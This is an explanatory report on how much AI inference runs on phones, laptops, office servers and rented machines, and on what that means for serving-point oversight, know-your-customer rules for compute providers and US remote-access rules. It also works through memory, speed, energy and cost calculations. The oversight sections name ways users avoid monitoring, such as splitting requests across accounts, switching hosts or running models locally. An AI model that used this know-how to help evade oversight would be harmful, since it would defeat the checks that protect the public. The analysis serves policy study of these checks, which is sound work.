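# AI inference outside the cloud: how much capable model use runs on personal devices, company servers and self-hosted machines, and what that means for oversight

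## Where models run and what oversight at the serving point does

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer, a translation or a block of code. It comes after training, the long computation that creates the model, and is repeated for every request. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) notes that most people access large language models through the cloud. They type a request into a web page or an app, and a company runs the model in a data centre and sends back the answer. The same computation can also run on a phone, a gaming computer or a server in an office basement, without a cloud company taking part.

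Where a model runs matters because much existing and proposed oversight of AI relies on the company that serves the model. A company that handles many users' requests can identify those users, keep records, filter requests and cut people off, which makes it a serving chokepoint. Estimates of how much use bypasses this chokepoint depend heavily on what one counts.

### Weights, open-weight models and quantization

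A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. To answer a request, a program loads the weights into memory and generates text one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time. This process doesn't need the internet, so a person who has the weights and enough memory to hold them can run the model at home.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, have weights that anyone can download and run.

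Quantization shrinks a model's file by storing each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which somewhat lowers quality. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran Meta's models on ordinary processors. According to Lee and colleagues, using 4-bit weights made it possible to fit a model with 7 billion weights into ordinary computer memory. Ollama, a popular tool for downloading and running models, depends on llama.cpp.

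### Six places where a request can go

| Where the model runs | Who can read the request | Who knows only the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own service | The developer | A cloud company that rents machines to the developer |
| A cloud company hosting an open-weight model | The hosting company | Any company that rents machines to the host |
| A cloud machine that the user rents | The user | The cloud company |
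| An organisation's own servers | The organisation | The hardware seller |
| A consumer graphics card | The user | The hardware seller, at most |
| A phone or laptop | The user, and the app that handles the text | The device maker |

When a developer serves its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it receives the text of each request and can tell which account sent it. Developers often rent the machines from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) mentions OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. In these arrangements, the developer is one very large customer of the cloud company, which need not know who the developer's users are.

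Hosted open-weight inference looks much the same to the user, but the request goes to a different company. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this market using data from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to competing hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts in late 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Hosts run nominally identical models with different quantization, length limits and safety wrappers (the filters and instructions a host puts around a model). A serving company still sees the request, but there are dozens of such companies, and a user banned by one host can probably get the same model from another. The routing service can also observe usage, since AI Ping's records include the model, host, timing and token counts of the calls it handles.

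On a rented cloud machine, the user installs the model and the cloud company supplies only the hardware. The company knows who is paying, which chips they rent and for how many hours. By design, it typically cannot keep or inspect the customer's code and data.

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers acts as the serving company for its staff. Its IT department can log every request, but an outside authority would have to know the servers exist and ask for the logs. When a model runs on a consumer graphics card, usually only the card's owner could log its use.

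Phones and laptops increasingly come with ready access to small models, such as Google's Gemini Nano on Android. *Local Inference*, a guide from the inference company Baseten, lists as an advantage that the user's data never leaves the device, but warns that even high-end phones struggle with models above one or two billion parameters. Baseten expects applications to run quick requests on the device and send demanding ones to a serving company's data centre.

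### Much self-hosting happens in the cloud

Self-hosted inference means that the user or the user's organisation runs the model, on owned or rented machines. Only the owned machines are outside the cloud, so treating all self-hosted use as outside the cloud inflates estimates of how much use has left the data centre.

Internet scans show how large the overlap can be. Ollama by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such open machines over 293 days. About 32% were in the networks of hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, and another 32% were in telecom and residential networks. Sorting the same machines by type of network operator instead put 56% on fixed-access telecom networks,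 a category that includes household internet providers. A separate scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found about 10,600 open instances, many of them at cloud and hosting companies.

These percentages cover only machines left open to the internet, which are not a representative sample of self-hosting. Household routers usually block incoming connections, so a scan is less likely to find a home machine than a rented server. The cloud's true share of self-hosting is therefore probably lower than the scans suggest, but it is still clearly too large to ignore. Cloud companies can identify the customers renting these machines and switch the machines off.

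### What a serving company can do

A serving company's controls start with the account, which requires an email address, often a payment card and sometimes an identity document. Each request arrives as readable text attached to that account. The company can store the text, run a classifier over it (typically a smaller model that scores text for signs of misuse such as malware development), refuse to answer, or pass the case to a human investigator. If the investigator finds abuse, the company can suspend the account and search its logs for accounts that behave similarly. SentinelLABS notes that providers have used such monitoring to end access for users in state-sponsored campaigns.

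*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the maturity of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of inference, using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production, which means only that the basis exists at a major provider. A separate analysis of adversaries found that this readiness holds only when the company running the service cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. A determined user can spread requests over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Ansari also treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in the ratings' coverage, because the mechanisms presuppose a provider between the user and the model.

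Privacy is a reason to limit this monitoring, because reading individual requests reveals far more about a person than recording that a company trained a model. Ansari describes the law on such monitoring as less developed than the technology. "Can read" in the table above therefore refers only to the ability to read requests, whether or not anyone does so.

### What a compute landlord can do

A company that rents out machines without running the model does not see the requests, so it cannot filter them. It has other powers, which two proposals describe in detail.

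In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a scheme modelled on the laws that require banks to identify their clients. A customer approaching a set amount of computation would have to provide proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The compute provider would verify these details, ask what the computation is for, check the names against government lists, report high-risk cases, and deny access where the rules require it.

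None of this requires a look at the customer's code or data, because landlords bill by the chip-hour and chip-hours convert into computation:

$$\text{operations} \le \text{chips} \times \text{hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak operations per second}.$$

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days can perform at most about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is about a quarter of the $10^{25}$ training operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. One chip is plenty for private use of an open-weight model, and the threshold is nearly 4,000 times what that chip can perform in 30 days.

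Egan and Heim focus on the development of frontier models and deliberately set inference aside. They suggest an initial threshold at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, so that the duties apply to only a few customers. They also anticipate that a developer could split a training run to stay below the threshold, much as bank clients split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting line, a practice known as "structuring". They argue for controlling rented access over controlling chip sales because a cloud provider can shut off access at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

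Heim and colleagues extend the idea into four roles for compute providers:

- A *securer* protects the data centre and helps to keep model weights from thieves. Current measures suffice against opportunists but not against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hackers.
- A *record-keeper* retains data on who used how much computing power. Providers already collect most of this for billing, so the role is highly feasible.
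- A *verifier* checks identities, estimates the computation used, and works out what kind of job the machines are doing. Training and large-scale inference leave different traces in power draw, chip activity and network traffic.
- An *enforcer* cuts off customers who break the rules. Cutting off an account is routine. Blocking one particular model isn't currently possible unless the provider inspects the customer's code or data.

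The verifier's role is the most technically interesting and the least proven. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers told AI jobs apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the researchers in such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations, and nobody was trying to disguise the jobs. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm sends a report about an innocent customer to a regulator. A perfect classifier would still show only that a machine is doing inference, and how much, because power readings look the same whether the model is summarising invoices or writing ransomware.

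Ansari argues that compute providers could act as intermediaries for oversight of inference as well as training, since the companies that rent out training clusters also serve requests, though identity checks would have to handle huge numbers of small, often automated calls. This works for hosted models, but not on a rented machine, where the provider receives no requests to inspect, or on hardware the user owns, where there is no provider.

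Parts of these proposals have moved towards law in the United States. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer duties for cloud infrastructure companies, according to *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Two years later the department still did not regard cloud computing services as exports. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the department control remote access.

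In November 2026 the department issued an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule imposes a licence requirement on advanced chips for overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, and it requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing performance, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units under the usual formula, so the threshold equals roughly 760 such chips. The rule's stated target is the training of advanced models. A user renting one chip is far outside the rule's scope, as under Egan and Heim's scheme.

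### Two meanings of "capable"

Whether models outside the serving chokepoint count as capable depends on the standard used. One standard is distance from the current frontier. Heim and colleagues adopt a British government definition of this kind, under which frontier models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The other standard is a fixed level of capability that a rule targets, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

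Comparing local models with the frontier gives an increasingly different picture over time from comparing them with a fixed level of capability. Suppose that the frontier lag, the time between the first closed model to reach some level and the first locally runnable model to match it, stays at one year. Local models then never catch up with the frontier, but they reach any fixed level a year after the first closed model did, and they stay that capable because the weights are already on people's disks. A stable lag can reassure an official worried about who leads in AI, but it gives an official worried about a particular weapon a year's notice before local models reach the relevant capability.

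Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme does not cover some models of concern, which they leave to other safeguards. In 2023, some less advanced models that did not need massive computing power already raised concerns about biochemical weapons.

### A share of what?

The share of AI use that runs outside the cloud can vary by a factor of a hundred or more, depending on whether it is measured in users, requests, tokens, computation or hard tasks completed. Imagine an office of 100 people. Eighty use a hosted chatbot, and each sends 20 requests a day, at 2,000 tokens per request. The other 20 have a small model on their laptops that completes lines of code, and each triggers 120 requests a day, at 100 tokens per request. The hosted model has 100 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token), and the laptop model has 4 billion. The office finishes 50 hard tasks a day, one of them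 with the laptop model.

| Denominator | Hosted | Local | Local share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Requests per day | 1,600 | 2,400 | 60% |
| Tokens per day | 3,200,000 | 240,000 | 7% |
| Computing power (tokens × active parameters) | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 9.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3% |
| Hard tasks per day | 49 | 1 | 2% |

Both the 60% and the 0.3% are accurate, so a vendor of laptop software could advertise the first and a cloud company could reply with the second. Computing power is the right denominator for forecasting chip demand, but for privacy the right one is closer to users or requests. Oversight of dangerous uses depends mostly on hard tasks, which are the most difficult of the five denominators to count.

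Shares in real data also depend on what is counted. In the scan by SentinelLABS, machines that appeared more than 100 times made up 13% of all machines but 76% of observations, while the 36% that appeared only once contributed less than 1% of observations. Li and colleagues give the most popular model family in their sample 32% of demand, but they count requests, which vary in length with the task, so the family's share of tokens could be quite different.

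## The arithmetic of running a model on a phone, laptop or office server

A machine's memory limits the size of the model it can run. The model's speed in answering one person depends mostly on how quickly the processor can read that memory. Two short formulas describe these limits and show why a large model costs much less per person to run when it serves hundreds of people at once.

### How much memory a model needs

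While a model runs, all of its weights have to be in memory, together with a cache that grows with the length of the text:

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8} + \text{cache}$$

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters need 4 GB, half the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB and fits on a gaming graphics card with 32 GB. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and needs about 500 GB.

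Actual files are often bigger, because the people who quantize a model tend to leave parts of it at 16 bits. Morishige (2026), in *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark*, tested a 29.6-billion-parameter model on a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work. At a uniform 4 bits the weights would take about 15 GB, but the 4-bit version Morishige used takes 25.4 GB because its image encoder and vocabulary tables stay at full precision. Similarly, the formula gives 408 GB for Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, but the 4-bit model takes about 493 GB, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. With working memory added, it does not fit on a single 512 GB machine.

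The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, which the model would otherwise have to recompute for each new token. Its size is the number of values stored per token in each layer, multiplied by the number of layers, the bytes per value and the number of tokens. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Kimi K2.6's cache at 265 MiB for about 8,500 tokens. That is roughly 33 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens would take about 4 GB.

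Other designs need much more or less. On Morishige's machine, a 64,000-token text took up about 1.1 GB with Muse Glimmer and would take roughly 7 GB with Google's Gemma4-31B, a model of similar size. Muse Glimmer's cache stays small because three quarters of its layers attend to only the previous 2,048 tokens. On a laptop with little spare memory, this difference can determine whether a long document fits.

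### How fast one user gets an answer

To generate a token, the processor has to fetch every active weight from memory and do one multiplication and one addition with it. For a single user the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic, which gives a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of active weights}}$$

The Apple M4 Max, the chip in some high-end MacBooks, reads 546 GB per second from memory. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the chip must read 16 GB per token to run one with 32 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. This limits it to about 34 tokens a second.

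| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling, 8 billion parameters | Ceiling, 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 15 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 68 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |
| Apple M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 137 tokens/s | 34 tokens/s |
| Apple M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 300 tokens/s | 75 tokens/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 448 tokens/s | 112 tokens/s |

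The M5 Ultra figures come from Apple (2026), and the graphics card figures come from Baseten. The speeds are calculated for dense models at 4 bits.

Measured speeds come fairly close to the ceiling. According to *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Meta reported 23.7 tokens a second for a 17.9 GB version of its model on an M4 Max, which means reading 424 GB per second, or 78% of the chip's bandwidth. Morishige's machine produced 11.7 tokens a second, slightly more than the 10.7 that the formula gives for a 25.4 GB file, probably because a text request doesn't use the image encoder, which accounts for about 3.6 GB. Without the encoder, the ceiling is about 12.5.

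The formula also predicts how much slower a phone will be. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran the same 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro and an M4 Max, which has 9.1 times the phone's bandwidth. The phone took 36.8 seconds per query and the M4 Max took 3.5, a ratio of 10.5. Going from 16 bits to 4 on the phone cut the time from 92.5 seconds to 36.8, a 2.5-fold gain compared with the fourfold gain in the formula.

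Speculative decoding can raise speed above the ceiling. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single read of the weights can yield two or three tokens. This raised Morishige's speed from 11.7 to 21.6 tokens a second but took up a quarter of the room for the cache.

When a model reads the prompt, it can process all the tokens in parallel, so each weight it fetches serves thousands of tokens and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 2 × 32 billion × 8,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ operations to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens. The programmer Simon Willison cites 100 trillion operations a second for the DGX Spark and 26 trillion for Apple's older M3 Ultra, so the first token would take at least 5 seconds on the Spark and 20 on the M3 Ultra. The M3 Ultra writes the answer faster because it has three times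 the Spark's bandwidth. The developers of Exo, a program that links several machines, used a Spark to read the prompt and a Mac to write the answer. Apple advertises prompt processing up to four times faster on the M5 Ultra than on the M3 Ultra, which would remove most of the Mac's disadvantage in reading prompts.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit machines with much memory

A mixture-of-experts model consists largely of sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 500 GB of memory, like any trillion-parameter model, but it reads only about 16 GB per token. At the M5 Ultra's memory bandwidth, it could in theory generate 75 tokens a second, compared with 2.4 for a dense model of the same size.

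Graphics cards have fast but small memory, so they are better for a dense model that fits. Apple's desktops and the DGX Spark have slower memory but more of it, which a mixture-of-experts model needs.

The largest of these models still require several machines, and their speed then depends on how the machines are connected. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports 25 tokens a second for the earlier Kimi K2 when each Mac can read the others' memory directly, and 5 over an ordinary connection. Apple promises at most a threefold speed-up from linking four machines. One person can therefore run a trillion-parameter model at a comfortable reading speed on about $40,000 of hardware.

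### Batching

A processor that serves one user spends most of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Batching uses that time to serve other users. The processor fetches a portion of the weights, applies it to the next token of every user in the batch, and then fetches the next portion. Reading the weights takes as long for 100 users as for one, but yields 100 tokens instead of one.

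Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that work as one machine, with 13.4 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Three quantities determine the time for a batch of *B* users:

- Reading 500 GB of weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes about 869 milliseconds in total, however many users there are.
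- Reading the caches takes 0.5 milliseconds per user.
- The arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user, 1 for the prompt and 0.5 for the answer.

The rack can calculate for some requests while it fetches data for others, so the slower of the two activities sets the time:

$$t = \max(1.5B,\; 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users, about 374,000 with 400, and about 667,000 with 869. At 869 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory, so adding more users doesn't raise the total. With 2,000 users, the total is the same and each user waits longer. Long prompts add arithmetic faster than they add reading, so the total stops rising with fewer users. With 25,000 input tokens, it stops at about 130 users.

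Real hardware falls short of its specifications, so Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a version with the same architecture. From the fit, Epoch inferred that chips achieve 65% of their nominal computing speed and 30% of their nominal bandwidth, which lowered the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens a second.

An M4 Max laptop cannot hold Kimi K2.6, but it can run a dense 32-billion-parameter model, which requires reading the same 16 GB per token, at a rate of at most 34 tokens a second. The rack therefore matches the output of nearly 12,000 such laptops, or more than 160 laptops per chip, with only about 1,050 times the bandwidth of one laptop. The remaining factor of 11, after deductions for real-world inefficiency, comes from sharing each read among many users.

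The figure of 400,000 is probably too high for everyday service. It is extrapolated from measured runs that used far fewer chips than a full rack. It also fits badly with Moonshot's prices. At $4.00 per million output tokens, a rack running at this rate all year would earn about $50 million from output alone, yet such racks cost a few million dollars and Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells close to cost. Longer prompts, idle hours and older chips could all account for the gap. Even at a tenth of the estimated throughput, each chip would still match the output of 16 laptops.

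Mixture-of-experts models should benefit less from batching than dense ones. Serving one user requires reading 16 GB of Kimi's weights per token. Tokens from 870 users together use nearly all the experts, so the rack has to read the full 500 GB, or 0.57 GB for each user's token. Batching therefore cuts the weights read per token by a factor of 28, compared with 870 for a dense model.

Small machines can batch too if they have several requests to handle. Morishige's DGX Spark produced 88.6 tokens a second for eight simultaneous requests, and each request ran only 3% slower than it would have alone. Batching gives part of the data centre's advantage to an office with a shared server or a programmer running several AI agents in parallel, but not to a person chatting on a laptop.

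### Energy

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how batching affects energy use on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip. They ran three models with one request at a time and with 64 at once, and calculated accuracy per joule by dividing the share of correct answers by the energy per query. Batches of 64 gave 11 to 20 times more accuracy per joule. The chip drew 883 watts instead of 255, but that power was shared among 64 requests. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the energy per query fell from 6,449 joules to 548.

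The mixture-of-experts model in the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gained the most, a factor of 19.7, although the arithmetic of reading weights predicts the opposite. Fixed overheads may explain this, because they matter most when a fast model handles a single request.

Batching explains only part of the data centre's advantage, because the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule than the M4 Max even when handling one request at a time. Combined with the gain from batching, this gives the B200 about 28 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max on the 8-billion-parameter model, and 31 times as much on gpt-oss-120b. These measurements cover only the AI chips and leave out cooling, networking and the rest of the data centre, but those overheads could not plausibly close a gap this large.

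Phones use less energy per query than desktops. In the comparison above, the iPhone took ten times as long as the M4 Max but drew 9.5 watts rather than 240, so it used about 350 joules per query, compared with 840 for the M4 Max.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day of 80 million queries in which a router sends easy questions to small models on Macs and hard ones to a large model in the cloud. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time saved 64% of the energy and 59% of the cost, compared with sending everything to the large model. The savings come mainly from using smaller models, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are not in themselves a case for local hardware. A data centre could run the same small models in batches and use even less energy.

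Electricity alone can use up most of the saving from running a model at home. An M4 Max that draws 240 watts and produces 27 tokens a second uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, which costs 37 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In August 2025, hosts charged 45 cents per million output tokens for Qwen3-32B, a dense model of this size.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Local machines became much more expensive in 2026. Memory costs rose roughly 350% in a year, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited by TechRadar. Apple stopped selling its 512 GB Mac Studio in March and by May offered no more than 96 GB. Demand added to the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that the popularity of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, pushed delivery times for small Macs with large memory from six days to six weeks.

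When the 512 GB version returned in November, it cost $22,299, up from $9,499 in 2025. The price of upgrading from 96 GB to 512 GB had risen from about $10 per added gigabyte to $37. Ordinary laptop prices rose too. Fortune (2026) found the same MacBook Pro at $1,699 on a Monday in June and $1,999 that Thursday.

| Machine | Memory | Price in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 36 GB | $2,499 |
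| Nvidia DGX Spark | 64 GB | $4,999 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96 GB | $5,499 |
| Mac Studio, fastest M5 Ultra | 256 GB | $10,799 |
| Mac Studio, fastest M5 Ultra | 512 GB | $22,299 |
| Nvidia DGX Station | 748 GB | about $91,100 |

The price of the smallest Mac Studio comes from Notebookcheck. Nvidia introduced the 64 GB Spark, a new version with half the memory, in October, according to *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026).

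Data centres pay more too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia has told its biggest customers that AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory. But expensive memory affects a single user far more. Someone who runs Kimi K2.6 alone needs 500 GB of memory, which costs about $18,600 at Apple's current rate, while the rack in Epoch AI's model has about 15 GB per user when it serves 870 users.

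### Owning a machine or renting by the token

A machine pays for itself once its owner has generated enough tokens that would otherwise have come from a hosting company:

$$\text{break-even tokens} = \frac{\text{price of the machine}}{\text{hosted price per token} - \text{electricity per token}}$$

The following table leaves out electricity, which favours owning, and assumes that the machine never rests.

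| Machine and model | Machine price | Hosted price per million output tokens | Break-even tokens | Tokens per second | Time to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGX Spark, 30 billion parameters, one request at a time | $4,999 | $0.45 | 11.1 billion | 22 | 16 years |
| The same, eight requests at a time | $4,999 | $0.45 | 11.1 billion | 159 | 2.2 years |
| Four 256 GB Mac Studios, Kimi K2.6, one request at a time | $43,196 | $4.00 | 10.8 billion | 40 | 8.6 years |
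| Server with eight data-centre chips, Kimi K2.6, 100 users | $500,000 | $4.00 | 125 billion | 3,500 | 1.1 years |

Several inputs are rough. The Spark rows use Morishige's speeds with speculative decoding and the 2025 price of Qwen3-32B. The Mac cluster's speed is the older cluster's 25 tokens a second plus about half, in line with the newer chip's higher bandwidth. The server's price and speed are assumptions. The speed is set at 35 tokens a second for each of 100 users, about what Moonshot's own service delivers.

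Hosts also charge for input, which changes the result somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 when a coding agent reads 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes and the host discounts repeated input. That is $12 per million output tokens, including the input, and it lowers the Mac cluster's break-even point to 3.6 billion tokens. Epoch AI also estimates that the average Meta employee uses about a million output tokens a day, so one person working at that rate would take about ten years to reach break-even.

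Falling token prices make owning look worse still. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, was 4 to 6 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been at launch. If the hosted price falls by a factor *f* each year, everything a machine will ever produce is worth only

$$\int_0^\infty f^{-t}\,dt = \frac{1}{\ln f}$$

years of its output at today's price. For a price that halves every year, that is 1.4 years. A machine that needs longer than this at today's prices will then never pay for itself, which rules out every row of the table except the server, and the server would take 2.2 years instead of 1.1.

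This somewhat overstates the owner's problem. Prices have fallen partly because small models have improved, and an owner can download those too. Epoch AI expects demand for tokens from large models to outgrow the supply of chips, which could also raise prices for a while.

### When owning makes sense anyway

Steady load is the strongest economic reason to own a server. The server in the table has to average about 1,000 tokens a second to pay for itself in four years at constant prices. That is enough to supply 28 people with text around the clock, or about 120 throughout a 40-hour working week. A software company whose agents work through the night could reach that load, but a law firm with 50 occasional users could not. Either would also have to pay someone to run the server.

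Many people already own a suitable machine, bought for games, video editing or work, so their only extra cost is electricity. They save little compared with using a hosted model of the same size (37 cents against 45), but they don't need to open an account or keep track of a bill. Apple advertises its Mac Studio as a way to run large models "without counting tokens".

A ship, mine or military site without a reliable connection needs a model on site, even if a hosted one would cost less per token. According to Baseten, skipping the network also saves tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which matters for live speech. On phones and laptops, heat and battery life limit how long a model can run.

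At these prices, keeping data private by running a model on one's own hardware costs an individual far more than using a host. A person who generates 100,000 tokens a day would pay a host about $16 a year for a 30-billion-parameter model and $146 for Kimi K2.6, not counting input. Spread over four years, the DGX Spark costs $1,250 a year and the Mac cluster $10,800. Few people will pay that much more to keep their chats at home, but a hospital or bank that is not allowed to send its records to an outside company might.

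Someone who wants to hide misuse from a serving company also has no reason to care about the break-even point. A small criminal group could afford $5,000 for a capable small model, or about $43,000 for a trillion-parameter one.

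## Tests of how capable locally run models are

Memory and bandwidth determine which models a machine can run, but not how good those models are. Researchers have tested the quality of local models in two ways. Some measure the frontier lag by finding which earlier closed model a local model now equals. Others collect questions that people put to hosted models and count how many a local model could have answered equally well.

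### The lag of a single gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lag for a computer with one top gaming card. It first worked out the largest model that fits on the card at 4 bits, with room for 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the record scores of open-weight models below these limits, and another to the records of frontier models. The lag at a score *s* is the time between the dates at which the two lines reach it:

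$$\text{lag}(s) = t_{\text{local}}(s) - t_{\text{frontier}}(s)$$

For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% about seven months earlier, in December 2024. Epoch AI averaged the distance between the lines on four measures, including the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

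| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Intelligence Index | A composite of several tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by people who compare two models' answers | 12.4 months |

On LM Arena, local models' lag behind frontier models was shorter than average by the end of the period, because local models gained 125 points a year and frontier models gained 80. At these rates, the lag shrinks by about five months for every 100 points of progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, from late July 2025, scored between an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so it lagged by eight or nine months.

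The allowance of 8,000 tokens is tight for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and some average 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the cache for that length takes 15 GiB, which would leave room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer models with small caches avoid much of this problem.

### Rough updates for 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings up to October 2026, has no newer estimate for a gaming graphics card, but some rough estimates can be made from published scores.

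In April 2026, two models small enough for such a card matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. According to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. GPT-5 has a stronger setting than either of these, so eight months probably understates how far the small models trail it.

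Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale, gives a longer lag. The hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B, another model that fits on an RTX 5090, was released in February 2026 and scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3, so the lag was at least ten months. The margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could be anywhere from three months to more than a year.

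The shortest lag comes from August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the small model was only one point behind GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which came out in March. That puts the small model a little over five months behind GPT-5.4.

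These estimates are crude, but together they suggest that models that run on a gaming card are still roughly five to ten months behind, much as they were in 2025.

### The shorter lag of the largest open models

The most often quoted lag is shorter because it covers open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI put it at three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and at four months between January and May 2026. The gap in 2026 averaged 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

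For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It recalculated all the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. This rule favors open models, and the average lag rises to six months if an open model must actually score higher than the closed one. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

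Neither figure is a good guide to what laptops can run. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB, Kimi K2.6 about 500 GB, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, about 850 GB. A company with its own servers can run these models, and GLM-5.2 also fits on the largest Mac Studio. In February 2026, the best open model was about 8 ECI points behind the frontier, and the Qwen model that fits on a gaming graphics card was about 12 points behind.

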